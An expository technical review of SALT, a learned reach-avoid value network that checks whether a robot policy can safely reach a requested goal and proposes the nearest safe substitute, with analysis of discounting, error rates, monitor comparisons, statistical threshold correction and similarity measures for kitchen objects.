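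The error can only go in this direction because the undiscounted minimum includes the option of judging a run immediately. This means $\max\{l, h\}$ is never below the true value, so mixing some of it in never lowers the result. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of approved states grows as $\gamma$ rises, never includes a state that fails, and under mild conditions approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their proof covers the exact solution of the discounted equation. A neural network only approximates that solution, and its estimates can be too high or too low.

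This caution increases with distance to the goal. In a longer row without a hole, the exact discounted value rejects goals 3 or more cells away when $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 or more when $\gamma = 0.99$, and 100 or more when $\gamma = 0.9999$. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in stochastic settings: discounting lowers the guaranteed probability of success on long tasks, even when the real probability is high.

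Programs therefore usually start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training. Hsu and colleagues found that learning became extremely slow if they started at about 0.99. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *λ-Reachability* that stable training needs $\gamma$ below 1, while accuracy needs it close to 1. Their method, which is for values that measure safety alone, looks several steps ahead along recorded runs and controls stability and accuracy with separate parameters.

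Another remedy is to put the discount somewhere else. Li, Lee and colleagues multiply only the next value by $\gamma$. In SALT's signs, their equation for a fixed policy would be

$$V(s) = \max\{ h(s), \min\{ l(s), \gamma V(s') \} \}$$

It is still a contraction, and the set of successful states is exact for every $\gamma$ because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign. Goal 3 from cell 0 gets −0.36 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and passes. However, the stalled robot now gets exactly 0, so the filter would have to accept only negative values, whereas SALT also accepts zero. From 100 cells away, a successful run would get about −0.00001. A network would have to distinguish that from 0, which may be hard to learn on long tasks unless $\gamma$ is high here too.

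### One policy's value and the best possible value

In Hsu and colleagues' original equation, the program looks at every action the machine could take and uses the one with the lowest next value. The result describes the best possible controller. SALT replaces that choice with the action that the robot's own policy would take. (The asterisk in $V_*^{\pi}$ stands for an exact solution of the equation, not for the best policy.)

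Suppose the robot in the row could also jump over a cell. A good controller would take it from cell 1 to 2 to 3, then over the hole to 5, so the best possible value for goal 5 is −0.5. The walking policy never jumps, so its value is still 1. The best possible value is never higher than the policy's, because the policy is one of the possible controllers. Every goal that passes for the policy is therefore achievable, but a goal that fails may be achievable too.

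SALT's car is probably a real case. It learned to reach (3, −3), (3, 0) and (3, 3) from demonstrations by controllers that an optimal-control program had computed separately for each point, but it crashes on its way to (3, 2), which lies between two of them. Nothing suggests that the same program could not have computed a controller for (3, 2) as well.

Other work on learned safety draws the same distinction. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) defines one reach-avoid value for a given policy and another for the best policy under worst-case disturbances. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) starts from fixed motion policies, so it doesn't need to search over controls. The safety value is the worst margin along the single path that the policy will follow.

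A filter that doesn't change the policy should use that policy's own value. If it used the best possible value, it would approve goal 5, and the walking robot would fall into the hole. Switching to the best possible controller would avoid the fall, but it would also change how the robot behaves on every other task. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem for safety values. The equation for the best possible value gives the largest safe set, but the corresponding policy is optimized for safety without regard to performance.

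Engineers would learn more from having both the policy's value and the best possible value. If only the policy's value is above zero, retraining could make the goal achievable. If both are above zero, no controller can reach the goal from that state, and someone has to change the machine or the room. Computing the best possible value on a grid is practical for the four-dimensional car but not for the arm, where a learned estimate would add its own errors.

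### The promise ends on arrival

Because the formula takes the minimum over $\tau$, a run's value is set at its best moment, and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. If the walking policy reached goal 3 and then continued into the hole, the value from cell 1 would still be −0.5.

Designers sometimes want the safety check to stop once the system reaches its goal. A reach-avoid condition can express a rule about order, and Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection before it reaches a position where any conflicting traffic can see it. Stopping the check on arrival is less desirable for a robot that fetches things. SALT's car cannot park at its goal, so approving a goal does not involve predicting where the car goes next. A robot arm also meets the condition if it lifts a bowl to the required height and then drops it.

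*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) contrasts reach-avoid with a stricter condition, stabilise-avoid, in which the system must stay safe for all time and settle inside the target set. Their method first finds a region within the target where the system can be held, then finds the states from which the system can reach that region safely. Fewer states qualify than under reach-avoid, and some targets contain no region where the system can be held.

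For the same reason, a filter cannot check a series of goals, such as those in clearing a table, one at a time. In *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Chen, Li and Yin (2025) work backwards from the last target. They compute the states from which it is achievable, and require the robot to be in one of those states when it reaches the second-to-last target. Repeating this back to the first target gives the exact set of starting states from which the robot can complete the whole series.

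### Why a sum of rewards is a different condition

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers give the robot a reward or penalty at each step, and the program looks for behaviour with the best discounted total. Good events can offset bad ones in that total, whereas in a reach-avoid problem nothing can make up for a collision. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) call reachability objectives "non-additive" because they depend on whether an event happens at all.

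Suppose that falling into the hole gives a penalty of 0.1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Ignoring the discount, the walk from cell 1 through the hole to cell 5 has a total reward of 0.9, so a monitor that approves any walk with a positive total approves it. A penalty larger than 1 would fix this example, but the designers would have to find a suitable penalty for each task, and one that works in one environment may fail in another.

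Hsu and colleagues tested this with a simulated particle that drifts upwards at a constant speed and can steer only left or right. It has to reach a target box and avoid three obstacles. They trained some networks on the reach-avoid value and others on summed penalties, with −1 for the target and a positive penalty for the obstacles, and repeated the training 50 times. With an obstacle penalty of 1, the summed penalties worked reasonably well, but the particle often passed close to obstacles because near misses carried no penalty. With an obstacle penalty of 0.1, learning was much slower than with the reach-avoid value. In a second environment with two thin obstacles, the policies trained on summed penalties failed to steer round them from the central region below. Ending each training run at the first collision helped at the sides but not in the centre.

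The comparison is slightly uneven because the summed-cost networks used a discount of 0.95 and the reach-avoid networks used 0.9999. With a discount of 0.95, an event 100 steps away has less than 1% of its original weight, which may explain some of the difference. But the basic objection to sums does not depend on the experiment, as the example of the hole in the row shows.

### The simulated car

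The first of SALT's two simulated environments is the four-dimensional driving task. The car's position is $(x, y)$, and every goal lies on the line $x = 3$. The speed is fixed at 1, and the policy controls only the turn rate, between −2 and 2 radians per second.

The target margin is the squared distance to the goal minus the squared radius of the target circle:

$$l_g(s) = \lVert (x, y) - g \rVert^2 - 0.5^2$$

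The goal margin is based on the squared distance from the centre of the circle, and is −0.25 at the centre and 8.75 at a distance of 3. The failure margin is the signed distance to the walls. This difference does not affect the sign of the value, but it means that a value of −0.2 cannot be read as 20 centimetres of clearance.

Jeong and colleagues trained the policy only on successful drives, 50 to each of the three demonstration points. The policy, a small network with three layers of 128 neurons, learned to reproduce the expert's rate of turn from the state and the goal.

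### The simulated arm

The second environment is the tabletop with three objects. The arm is a Franka Panda, which has seven joints. Nineteen numbers describe the physical situation:

- seven for the position and orientation of the gripper
- two for whether its left and right fingers are open or closed
- seven for the position and orientation of the requested object
- three for the position of the gripper relative to that object

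The twentieth dimension is the label of the requested object. At each step the policy outputs seven numbers, which set the gripper's speed in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and whether it opens or closes.

Ten of the nineteen physical numbers refer to the requested object, so when the filter tests the brown bowl in place of the red one, it has to replace those ten numbers as well as the label. The network gets no information about where the other two objects are.

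The target margin is the squared difference between the object's height and a target height of 0.8 metres, minus a tolerance. The failure margin is

$$h_g(s) = \min\big\{\, [\text{a finger is closed}],\ \lVert p^{rel} \rVert - 0.1 \,\big\}$$

where $p^{rel}$ is the relative position of the gripper and the object. The minimum works as an "and". The margin is positive only if a finger is closed and the object is more than 0.1 metres away, which means that the gripper has closed on nothing.

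The first entry is a yes-or-no test, which fits the theory badly because margin functions are supposed to change gradually from state to state, and this one jumps. The number that stands for "no" also matters. If it were 0, an open gripper far from the object would have a margin of exactly 0, the discounted equation would give a value above zero from every such state, and the filter would reject everything. The program therefore presumably uses a negative number.

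"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this environment. Hitting the table or knocking over the mug on the way to the bowl does not count as a failure unless the gripper ends up closed and empty. Designers could add these events to the failure set by taking the maximum of several margins, but the network would then need information about where the other objects are.

For the demonstrations, a person controlled the simulated arm remotely and successfully lifted each object 100 times. The policy network has two layers of 1,024 neurons. Every five rounds of training, Jeong and colleagues ran the current version 50 times, and they kept the version with the highest success rate.

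### Training the value network

Jeong and colleagues kept the policy fixed while they trained a separate network to estimate its reach-avoid value. At each training step, the program takes a state and a goal, uses the policy to choose an action, and simulates the next state. It then puts the network's current estimate for that next state into the discounted equation, and adjusts the network so that its estimate for the first state moves closer to the resulting value. The simulator uses the equations of motion for the car and the MuJoCo physics engine for the arm.

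Both value networks have three layers of 512 neurons. Pretraining used 50,000 iterations on randomly chosen states so that the network would learn the two margins, a sensible starting point because the discounted equation reduces to $\max\{l, h\}$ when $\gamma = 0$. The main training ran for 400,000 iterations on one graphics card, while $\gamma$ rose from 0.9 to 0.9999. Runs lasted at most 400 steps (40 seconds of simulated time) for the car and 500 steps (50 seconds) for the arm.

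The final discount, $\gamma = 0.9999$, suits the car's task. A car that drives straight toward a goal 6 units away and stays more than 0.25 from every wall has a value of −0.25 without a discount. With the final discount, the exact value is about −0.18, so the goal passes comfortably, but with $\gamma = 0.999$ it would be about +0.48 and the filter would reject a drive that ends safely.

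## How far a learned value function can be trusted

The exact reach-avoid value is correct for the simulated physics, and the exact discounted value errs only on the side of caution. A trained network approximates the discounted value, but training alone does not give it either property. Jeong and colleagues write that their discounted value will "always be more conservative" than the undiscounted one. This is true of the equation's solution but not necessarily of the network, whose errors they measured separately.

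### Where the errors come from

The row of cells from the previous section shows how one error can spread. With goal 5, the hole in cell 4 has the value 1, but suppose the network outputs −0.1. Training then moves the estimate for cell 3 towards $\max\{-1, \min\{1.5, -0.1\}\} = -0.1$, and the estimates for cells 2, 1 and 0 follow, so the filter approves a walk through the hole from every cell to its left. Further training should correct the estimate for the hole, but a network has to fit many states at once and may keep an error where the value changes abruptly.

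Raising $\gamma$ makes the filter less needlessly restrictive, but it also removes caution that could have compensated for the network's errors. By the end of training, when $\gamma$ is 0.9999, the discount offers little protection against those errors.

Hsu and colleagues found such errors in their own experiments. When they stored a separate value for each cell of a grid, the approved set always lay inside the true one, as their theorem predicts. With neural networks, the false-success rate was higher than the false-failure rate (a false failure is the rejection of a goal that the policy would have achieved safely) in all four systems for which they report both:

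| System | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns quickly | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game between two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, trace a similar problem in DeepReach to its training objective, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Such an objective does not make dangerous errors rarer than wasteful ones. Even a very good fit may not prevent dangerous errors. Value functions have kinks, where their slope changes suddenly, and according to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that satisfies the equation everywhere except at the kinks is too optimistic there.

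### SALT's error rates

Jeong and colleagues compared the sign of the network's output with the outcome of a simulated run. For the car, they did this at every point on a grid. The arm's state has too many dimensions for a grid, so they drew 1,000 state-goal pairs from the region where the network's output was close to zero, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. They chose this region because a monitor depends on an accurate boundary between approval and rejection.

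The first four rows of the table give the published results as shares of all cases. The last three are arithmetic from those shares.

| | Car, whole grid | Arm, near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 55.51% | 59.98% |
| Correct rejections | 39.48% | 14.55% |
| False successes | 1.28% | 12.64% |
| False failures | 3.72% | 12.83% |
| Failing cases that the filter approves | 3.1% | 46.5% |
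| Achievable goals that the filter rejects | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| Approved goals that fail | 2.3% | 17.4% |

The arm's false-success share is 12.64%, but only 27% of its cases fail at all, so the filter approves nearly half of the failing cases. About one in six approved runs in this sample goes wrong.

The sample was deliberately difficult, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often the arm would fail in ordinary use. They are also not a worst case, because the sampled states come from near the network's own boundary and leave out any state in which the network confidently approves a goal that fails.

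### Comparison with other monitors

In a second test, Jeong and colleagues compared SALT with two other monitors, again on 1,000 cases and 10 seeds. One was the ensemble described earlier, which flags disagreement among five policies. The other, RewardSum, predicts the outcome of the whole run, as SALT does, but learns an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. A false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a failing run that the monitor does not flag.

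| Task | Monitor | Correct approvals | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed failures | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Ensemble | 65.97% | 1.92% | 12.31% | 19.80% | 0.80 |
| Car | RewardSum | 53.35% | 5.95% | 4.87% | 35.78% | 0.72 |
| Car | SALT | 57.00% | 37.34% | 1.28% | 4.38% | 0.95 |
| Arm | Ensemble | 34.61% | 27.45% | 32.65% | 5.26% | 0.65 |
| Arm | RewardSum | 64.47% | 4.67% | 8.85% | 22.01% | 0.81 |
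| Arm | SALT | 61.21% | 13.23% | 13.23% | 12.33% | 0.83 |

The paper does not compare these monitors with one that never raises a flag. Such a monitor is right whenever the policy succeeds, so its accuracy equals the share of successful runs. The next table is calculated from the published shares.

| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
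|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Ensemble | 8.8% | 15.7% | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| Car | RewardSum | 14.3% | 8.4% | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Car | SALT | 89.5% | 2.2% | 94.3% | 58.3% |
| Arm | Ensemble | 83.9% | 48.5% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Arm | RewardSum | 17.5% | 12.1% | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| Arm | SALT | 51.8% | 17.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

For the car, SALT performs much better than the other two methods. RewardSum misses most failures, which fits the earlier objection to sums. The ensemble's poor result may be partly due to its threshold, a variance of 2.5, which Jeong and colleagues tuned by hand to minimise errors. The car's turn rate lies between −2 and 2, so if three policies turned as hard as possible in the same direction while the other two drove straight on, the variance would still be only about 1.

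The car comparison is also uneven because the monitors were tested on different mixes of cases. About 42% of runs fail in the samples for SALT and RewardSum, but only 22% in the ensemble's.

SALT's own car results differ between the two tests. It approved 3.1% of failing cases on the grid and 10.5% in the random sample. The figure 1.28% appears in both published tables, for false successes in the first and false alarms in the second. This may be a coincidence, or one table may have two entries swapped. The safest estimate is that between 3% and 11% of the car's failing goals pass.

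For the arm, SALT's accuracy of 74.44% is the same as that of never flagging, because its flags are right and wrong equally often (13.23% of runs each). SALT still has some use because it catches about half of the failures, with one false alarm for each failure caught, whereas never flagging catches none. The ensemble catches about 84% of failures but flags almost half of the runs that would have succeeded.

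Which monitor is best depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a quarter of requests fail, as in SALT's arm sample, and the error rates in the table hold. If the two errors are equally bad, SALT is no better or worse than never flagging. SALT is best if a missed failure is up to about three times as bad as a false alarm, the ensemble is best from there to about nine times, and flagging everything is best above that. This calculation leaves out SALT's advantage of raising its flags before the arm moves.

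SALT's accuracy for the arm is almost the same in both tests, 74.4% and 74.5%, although one used cases near its boundary and the other used random cases, which might be expected to be easier. Either the random cases also lay close to the boundary, or the errors are not concentrated there.

### What the F1 score and the 25% claim measure

The F1 score combines two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. It depends on which outcome counts as "positive", and the published scores treat success as positive, although the monitor's job is to detect failure. For SALT and the arm, the calculation is

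$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 61.21}{2 \times 61.21 + 13.23 + 12.33} \approx 0.83$$

A monitor that never flags would score 0.85 on the same cases. If failure counts as positive, 13.23 replaces 61.21 in the calculation and SALT's score falls to 0.51, below the ensemble's 0.59 but above RewardSum's 0.23. For the car, SALT leads under either definition. When failure is positive, it scores 0.93, against 0.11 and 0.23 for the other two methods.

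According to the paper's introduction, SALT detects failures "25% more accurately" than baselines that consider only the uncertainty of individual actions, meaning the ensemble. SALT's overall accuracy is 26 percentage points higher than the ensemble's for the car and 12 points higher for the arm, so the claim roughly fits the car. As a measure of failures caught, the figure understates SALT's lead for the car, where SALT catches 90% and the ensemble 9%, and is wrong for the arm, where the ensemble catches more.

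### Checking the network by simulation

Hsu and colleagues propose treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". The program simulates the network's recommended policy from the current state and uses the simulated outcome instead of the network's prediction. For their two cars, this reduced false successes to zero. False failures hardly changed, at 4.8% and 2.5%.

The zero follows from the definition, since the same simulator is used to approve a run and to determine whether it succeeded. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the simulator.

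Jeong and colleagues used a simulator to decide which of SALT's predictions were correct, so a filter that ran this simulator before approving a goal would have made no errors in their tests. With three objects on a table, it would need at most three runs of 500 steps. The network is more useful when there are many candidates. A search over 100 possible goals for the car would need up to 40,000 simulated steps, while the network can evaluate all 100 at once. A program could use the network to rank the candidates and simulate only the best few. Outside the laboratory, however, someone has to build a simulator of the actual kitchen and specify where every object is. SALT already assumes access to such privileged information, which Jeong and colleagues name as a limitation.

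Simulation can also check single actions while a robot is moving. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters built from the same learned fallback policy. One relied on the learned value, while the other used predictive shielding, which simulates each proposed action followed by the fallback. Both were tested on a simulated wheeled robot in two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall.

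Over five training runs per task, the value-based filter let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. The simulation-based filter let none through, but it needs an accurate simulator and a known safe state to end in. For this robot, that state was standing still. SALT's car cannot stop, so it has no such state.

Policies trained with the simulation-based filter also earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and in the circling task they earned more and learned faster.

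*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) does not use a learned value function. At every step, its filter samples hundreds of continuations after the proposed action and simulates each one. If at least one is safe, the robot takes the action and stores that continuation as a backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup from the previous step.

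Safety here is guaranteed if the motion model is exact, every continuation ends in a set where the robot can stay safe, and the filter finds a safe continuation at the first step. The statistics concern only unnecessary interventions. If the filter intervenes after drawing 757 samples, it is nearly certain that at most 10% of the continuations it might have drawn were safe.

At a simulated junction with five vehicles, the original controller caused collisions in 15 of 100 test cases. The filter prevented them all but intervened in 38 cases, so at least 23 of those 38 would have ended without a collision anyway.

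### Correcting the threshold

Running a simulation for every request may take too long. Engineers can instead run many simulations beforehand and use the results to choose a stricter threshold $-\delta$, with $\delta > 0$, so that the filter approves a goal only if $V \le -\delta$. Jeong and colleagues suggest such corrections as future work, citing *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023).

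In this method, one draws $N$ random cases that the filter would approve, simulates them all and counts the failures, $k$. One then chooses a failure share $\epsilon$ and a small probability $\beta$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^{i} (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $k$ failures if the true share were $\epsilon$. If this probability is tiny, the true share is almost certainly lower. With no failures, the sum reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Showing that at most 1% of approved cases fail, with a one-in-a-million chance of being misled by the sample, requires 1,375 runs without a failure.

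An earlier method by the same researchers allowed no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force a very strict threshold. In a problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, allowing some failures lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the volume of the approved set from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction, the technique behind KnowNo, leads to the same formula.

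A stricter threshold works only if the network ranks cases well, giving lower values to safer ones. One of Lin and Bansal's examples is a rocket that has to land without entering no-go zones, which is a reach-avoid problem like SALT's. They required 99.99% safety, and no threshold could meet that requirement without rejecting every case. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, penalizing optimistic errors much more heavily than cautious ones, and recovered an approved set with a volume of 0.19.

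If many thresholds are tried on the same sample and the best is kept, one of them may pass by luck. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, correct for this by dividing $\beta$ by the number of thresholds. This requires a small increase in runs, from 1,375 to 1,673 for 20 thresholds in the example above. They also allow for a bounded disturbance, such as wind, by requiring extra clearance that grows during the run. If the limits on the disturbance are right, the guarantee covers some differences between the simulation and the real robot.

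In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara and Yang (2025) use conformal prediction to decide when to switch from the ordinary controller to a learned safe policy. They also test several independently trained value functions combined into one filter.

All these statistical guarantees hold on average over the distribution the engineers sampled. Suppose they sample the arm's three objects equally often and show that at most 1% of approved cases fail. The red bowl could still fail in 3% of its approved cases if the other two objects never failed, and someone who always asks for the red bowl would see that 3% failure rate. The engineers could solve this by testing each object separately, but they can't do the same for every point on the car's line. Searching for alternatives changes the distribution again, because the program then picks the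 goals itself.

### Training and proving caution

Another approach is to change the training so that errors fall mostly on the safe side. ConDR, Givens and colleagues' method, does this for problems in which a system only has to avoid failure. Its main penalty applies when the network violates the safety equation in the dangerous direction, and aims for a margin $\epsilon$ beyond what the equation requires. This penalty alone would let the network label every state unsafe, so a further term keeps the estimates as close to the limit as the margin permits.

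Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and that it differs from the true value by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of the prediction. In tests on four systems with 3 to 13 dimensions, ConDR misclassified fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than two earlier methods, but it intervened slightly more often.

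A trained network only approximates this solution. If the network satisfies the equation to within $\delta$ at every state, shifting the threshold by $\delta$ times the prediction length restores the guarantee. But there are infinitely many states, so checking a finite sample can only show that this bound probably holds.

Formal verification can replace the sample with a proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a procedure in which engineers train one network to imitate the controlled robot's motion and another to give its value. A verifier searches for states that break the safety conditions, and engineers train the value network on these counterexamples until the proof succeeds. For robots with nonlinear motion, the resulting certificate holds for the network that imitates the robot, which may differ from the robot. Muenprasitivej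 and Aksaray make this point about an earlier method of this type.

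## Finding the closest safe goal

When the value network rejects a request, SALT searches the other goals for a replacement. Jeong and colleagues write this search as an optimisation problem:

$$g_R = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ d\big(\mathcal{E}(g), \mathcal{E}(g_H); \theta\big) \quad \text{subject to } V^{\pi}(s; g) \le 0$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals that the robot accepts. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a goal into a form that a program can compare, such as a pair of coordinates or a list of an object's properties. The similarity measure $d$ gets smaller as two goals get closer, and $\theta$ is the person's purpose. The constraint depends on what the robot can do, and the objective depends on what the person wants. A reference governor's full projection has the same form but always uses the ordinary distance between set-points, whereas SALT's designers have to choose $d$.

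### How the search works

The arm has only three possible goals, so the program evaluates them all, discards those with a value above zero and takes the closest of the rest. Suppose a person asks for the red bowl, which fails, while the brown bowl and the red mug both pass. A sensible measure of closeness puts the brown bowl closer if the person wants to drink soup and the red mug closer if they are sorting dishes by colour, even though the safety results are the same in both cases.

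The car's goal can be any point on a line, so the program cannot list them all, and because the constraint is a neural network, no formula gives the nearest point that satisfies it. The program samples instead:

1. Draw 100 candidates from a normal distribution centred on the requested goal, with a variance of 0.1.
2. Evaluate each candidate with the value network and discard those above zero.
3. If any candidates remain, propose the one closest to the request.
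4. If none remain, double the variance and draw 100 new candidates.
5. If the wider searches find nothing either, ask the person for a new goal.

Jeong and colleagues report that they rarely had to increase the variance. They do not specify how many doublings should come before the last step.

In the paper's example, the requested goal is (3, 2), the point that makes the car crash. The value network rejects it, and SALT proposes a different point on the line, which passes. A variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.32, so roughly 95% of the first candidates have a second coordinate between 1.4 and 2.6. If the nearest passing goal were half a unit away, the closest passing sample of the 100 would typically lie only about 0.03 beyond it.

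The doubling matters when the nearest passing goal is farther away. Suppose every point from (3, 1) downwards passed and every point above it failed. The first 100 samples would include a passing goal 8% of the time, the next 100 would include one 72% of the time, and the 100 after that would almost always include one.

For a goal on a line, sampling isn't really necessary. The line is 6 units long, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 601 points, and a network can evaluate them all in one batch. Sampling is more useful when a goal has several components and a fine grid would be too large.

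### What counts as a small change

The search minimises the change to the goal, which may differ from the change to what the person gets. The car's target is a circle of radius 0.5 around the requested point, so if SALT proposes a point 0.4 away, a car that drives through the proposed point also reaches the original target. The policy fails on the input (3, 2), but a slightly different input might produce a drive that satisfies the original request. SALT does not search for such drives because it uses the same $g$ as both the policy's input and the centre of the target. Searching for them would require a value function with two goals, one for each role.

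Another way to define a minimal change is to count the parts of a request that the robot omits. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, split an instruction into sub-tasks and have a language model judge each one. If several harmless sub-tasks are dangerous in combination, their program removes the smallest set that eliminates the danger. In one example, a person asks a robot to tidy a living room, switch on the TV and balance an open bottle on top of it. The robot leaves out the bottle and does the rest. This definition needs no measure of similarity between objects, but it can't help someone who asked for a single thing, because removing the only sub-task means refusing the request.

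SALT's optimisation also sets no upper limit on $d$. It returns the closest passing goal, however far that is from the request, so the robot could offer a wine glass to a person who asked for a soup bowl if nothing else passed. Designers could add a maximum distance, beyond which the robot would report that it had found no good alternative. The size of $d$ would then have to reflect how different two goals are, whereas the current search only needs $d$ to rank goals in the right order.

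### Four similarity measures

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two positions. It suits the car, because a driver who can't stop at one point will often accept a point nearby. For objects on a table, however, it makes the object closest to a mug the best substitute, regardless of what that object is. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested three measures that account for what the objects are.

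CosineSim works on text. A pretrained language network called BERT turns a description of each object, together with the purpose, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program then compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_g, w_{g_H}) = \frac{w_g \cdot w_{g_H}}{\lVert w_g \rVert\, \lVert w_{g_H} \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and falls as they diverge. The paper uses this number directly as $d$, but minimising it would select the least similar object, so the program presumably reverses the sign.

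The LLM measure prompts GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, with the purpose and the requested object to identify the most closely related item. It needs no training data and no list of properties.

The last measure, SIRL, learns from a person's choices. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, developed it to compare robot movements. The program shows three items, and the person picks the two that are most alike. A network then learns to place the chosen pair close together and the third item farther away. For an anchor $A$, a similar item $P$ and a dissimilar item $N$, the penalty during training is

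$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\, d(A, P) - d(A, N) + \alpha,\ 0 \,\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin. With $\alpha = 1$, distances of 0.5 to the similar item and 2 to the dissimilar one give no penalty. If the dissimilar item were only 1.2 away, the penalty would be 0.3, and training would push it outwards. Neither item in the chosen pair is naturally the anchor, so the program adds up the penalty with each in that role.

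The items in SALT's version are objects. The network takes 20 numbers describing each object's properties, such as its colour, material and possible uses, and compresses them into a shorter list that depends on the purpose. Someone sorting by colour who sees a red mug, a white mug and a red bowl would pair the two red objects. After enough such choices, the network should give colour a high weight and shape a low one.

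### The test with kitchen objects

Jeong and colleagues compared CosineSim, the LLM measure and SIRL on ten kitchen objects, such as cups, pitchers, teapots and ramekins, and three purposes: sorting by colour, microwaving soup and serving wine at a formal dinner. For each purpose, they chose five objects as requests and had each method rank the other nine by similarity. SIRL put the right object first in 12 of the 15 cases, and the other two methods did so in 9 each. Random guessing would get between one and two right on average.

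A difference of three cases is weak evidence. Even if SIRL was right in all nine cases that another method got right, plus three more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four. In another comparison, which scored the whole ranking, SIRL was more consistently accurate across the purposes, with the clearest advantage for the formal dinner. The LLM measure usually beat CosineSim.

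The score for the whole ranking is the share of the 36 pairs of objects that a method puts in the right order. Jeong and colleagues adapted it from Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ by giving a wrongly ordered pair 0 instead of −1. Without ties, the new score equals $(\tau + 1)/2$, so it ranks the methods exactly as $\tau$ does. A mistake at the bottom of the list still counts as much as one at the top, although Jeong and colleagues explain that mistakes near the bottom matter less.

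The larger problem is that no real person took part. A program simulated the human, using a fixed rule for which properties mattered for each purpose, and supplied both SIRL's training choices and the correct test answers. SIRL also received the properties as numbers, while the other methods worked from descriptions. The test shows that a network can recover a consistent rule from examples when it has the relevant properties as input, but not that it could learn a real person's idea of similarity, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

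Bobu and colleagues tested the original SIRL with people. Ten volunteers, most with a technical background, each compared 100 sets of three robot-arm movements that differed in how close the arm came to a table and to a laptop. The network trained on their answers predicted these two distances about twice as well as an untrained one. It also helped a robot learn each volunteer's preferences, but the effect was much smaller than with simulated people. Some volunteers found it hard to weigh one distance against the other, and some changed their judgement when they viewed the movements from a different angle.

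That network was trained on the volunteers' pooled answers, not personalised to each of them. It worked almost as well for a volunteer whose answers Bobu and colleagues had left out of the training. People may therefore be able to share one similarity measure, although the volunteers had all heard beforehand which two distances were of interest.

Collecting enough answers from one person could be tedious. With Bobu and colleagues' simulated arm, 100 comparisons were too few to beat an untrained network, and the method needed several hundred. Ten kitchen objects form only 120 possible sets of three, so one person could answer a question about every set for a single purpose. But it would be easier to ask that person directly which objects could replace which. A learned measure becomes worthwhile when new objects arrive, provided someone supplies their properties.

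The two pretrained methods made understandable mistakes. When the request was a red mug and the purpose was to sort by colour, both ranked a white mug first, which matched the type of object but not the purpose. The right object was still usually among each method's top three.

### Newer evidence on language models and similarity

GPT-4o is old for the field, but a newer model may not do better. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how closely its similarity judgements match people's. The researchers asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about which of two things was more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects and animals. They built a map of similarities from each model's answers and compared it with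 a map based on 4.7 million judgements by more than 12,000 people.

Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, and larger models generally did too. However, GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that score far lower on reasoning tests. FastText, an older and much smaller system that gives each word one fixed embedding, did notably well. The models matched people more closely on containers and furniture than on food and animals, which is encouraging for a kitchen robot.

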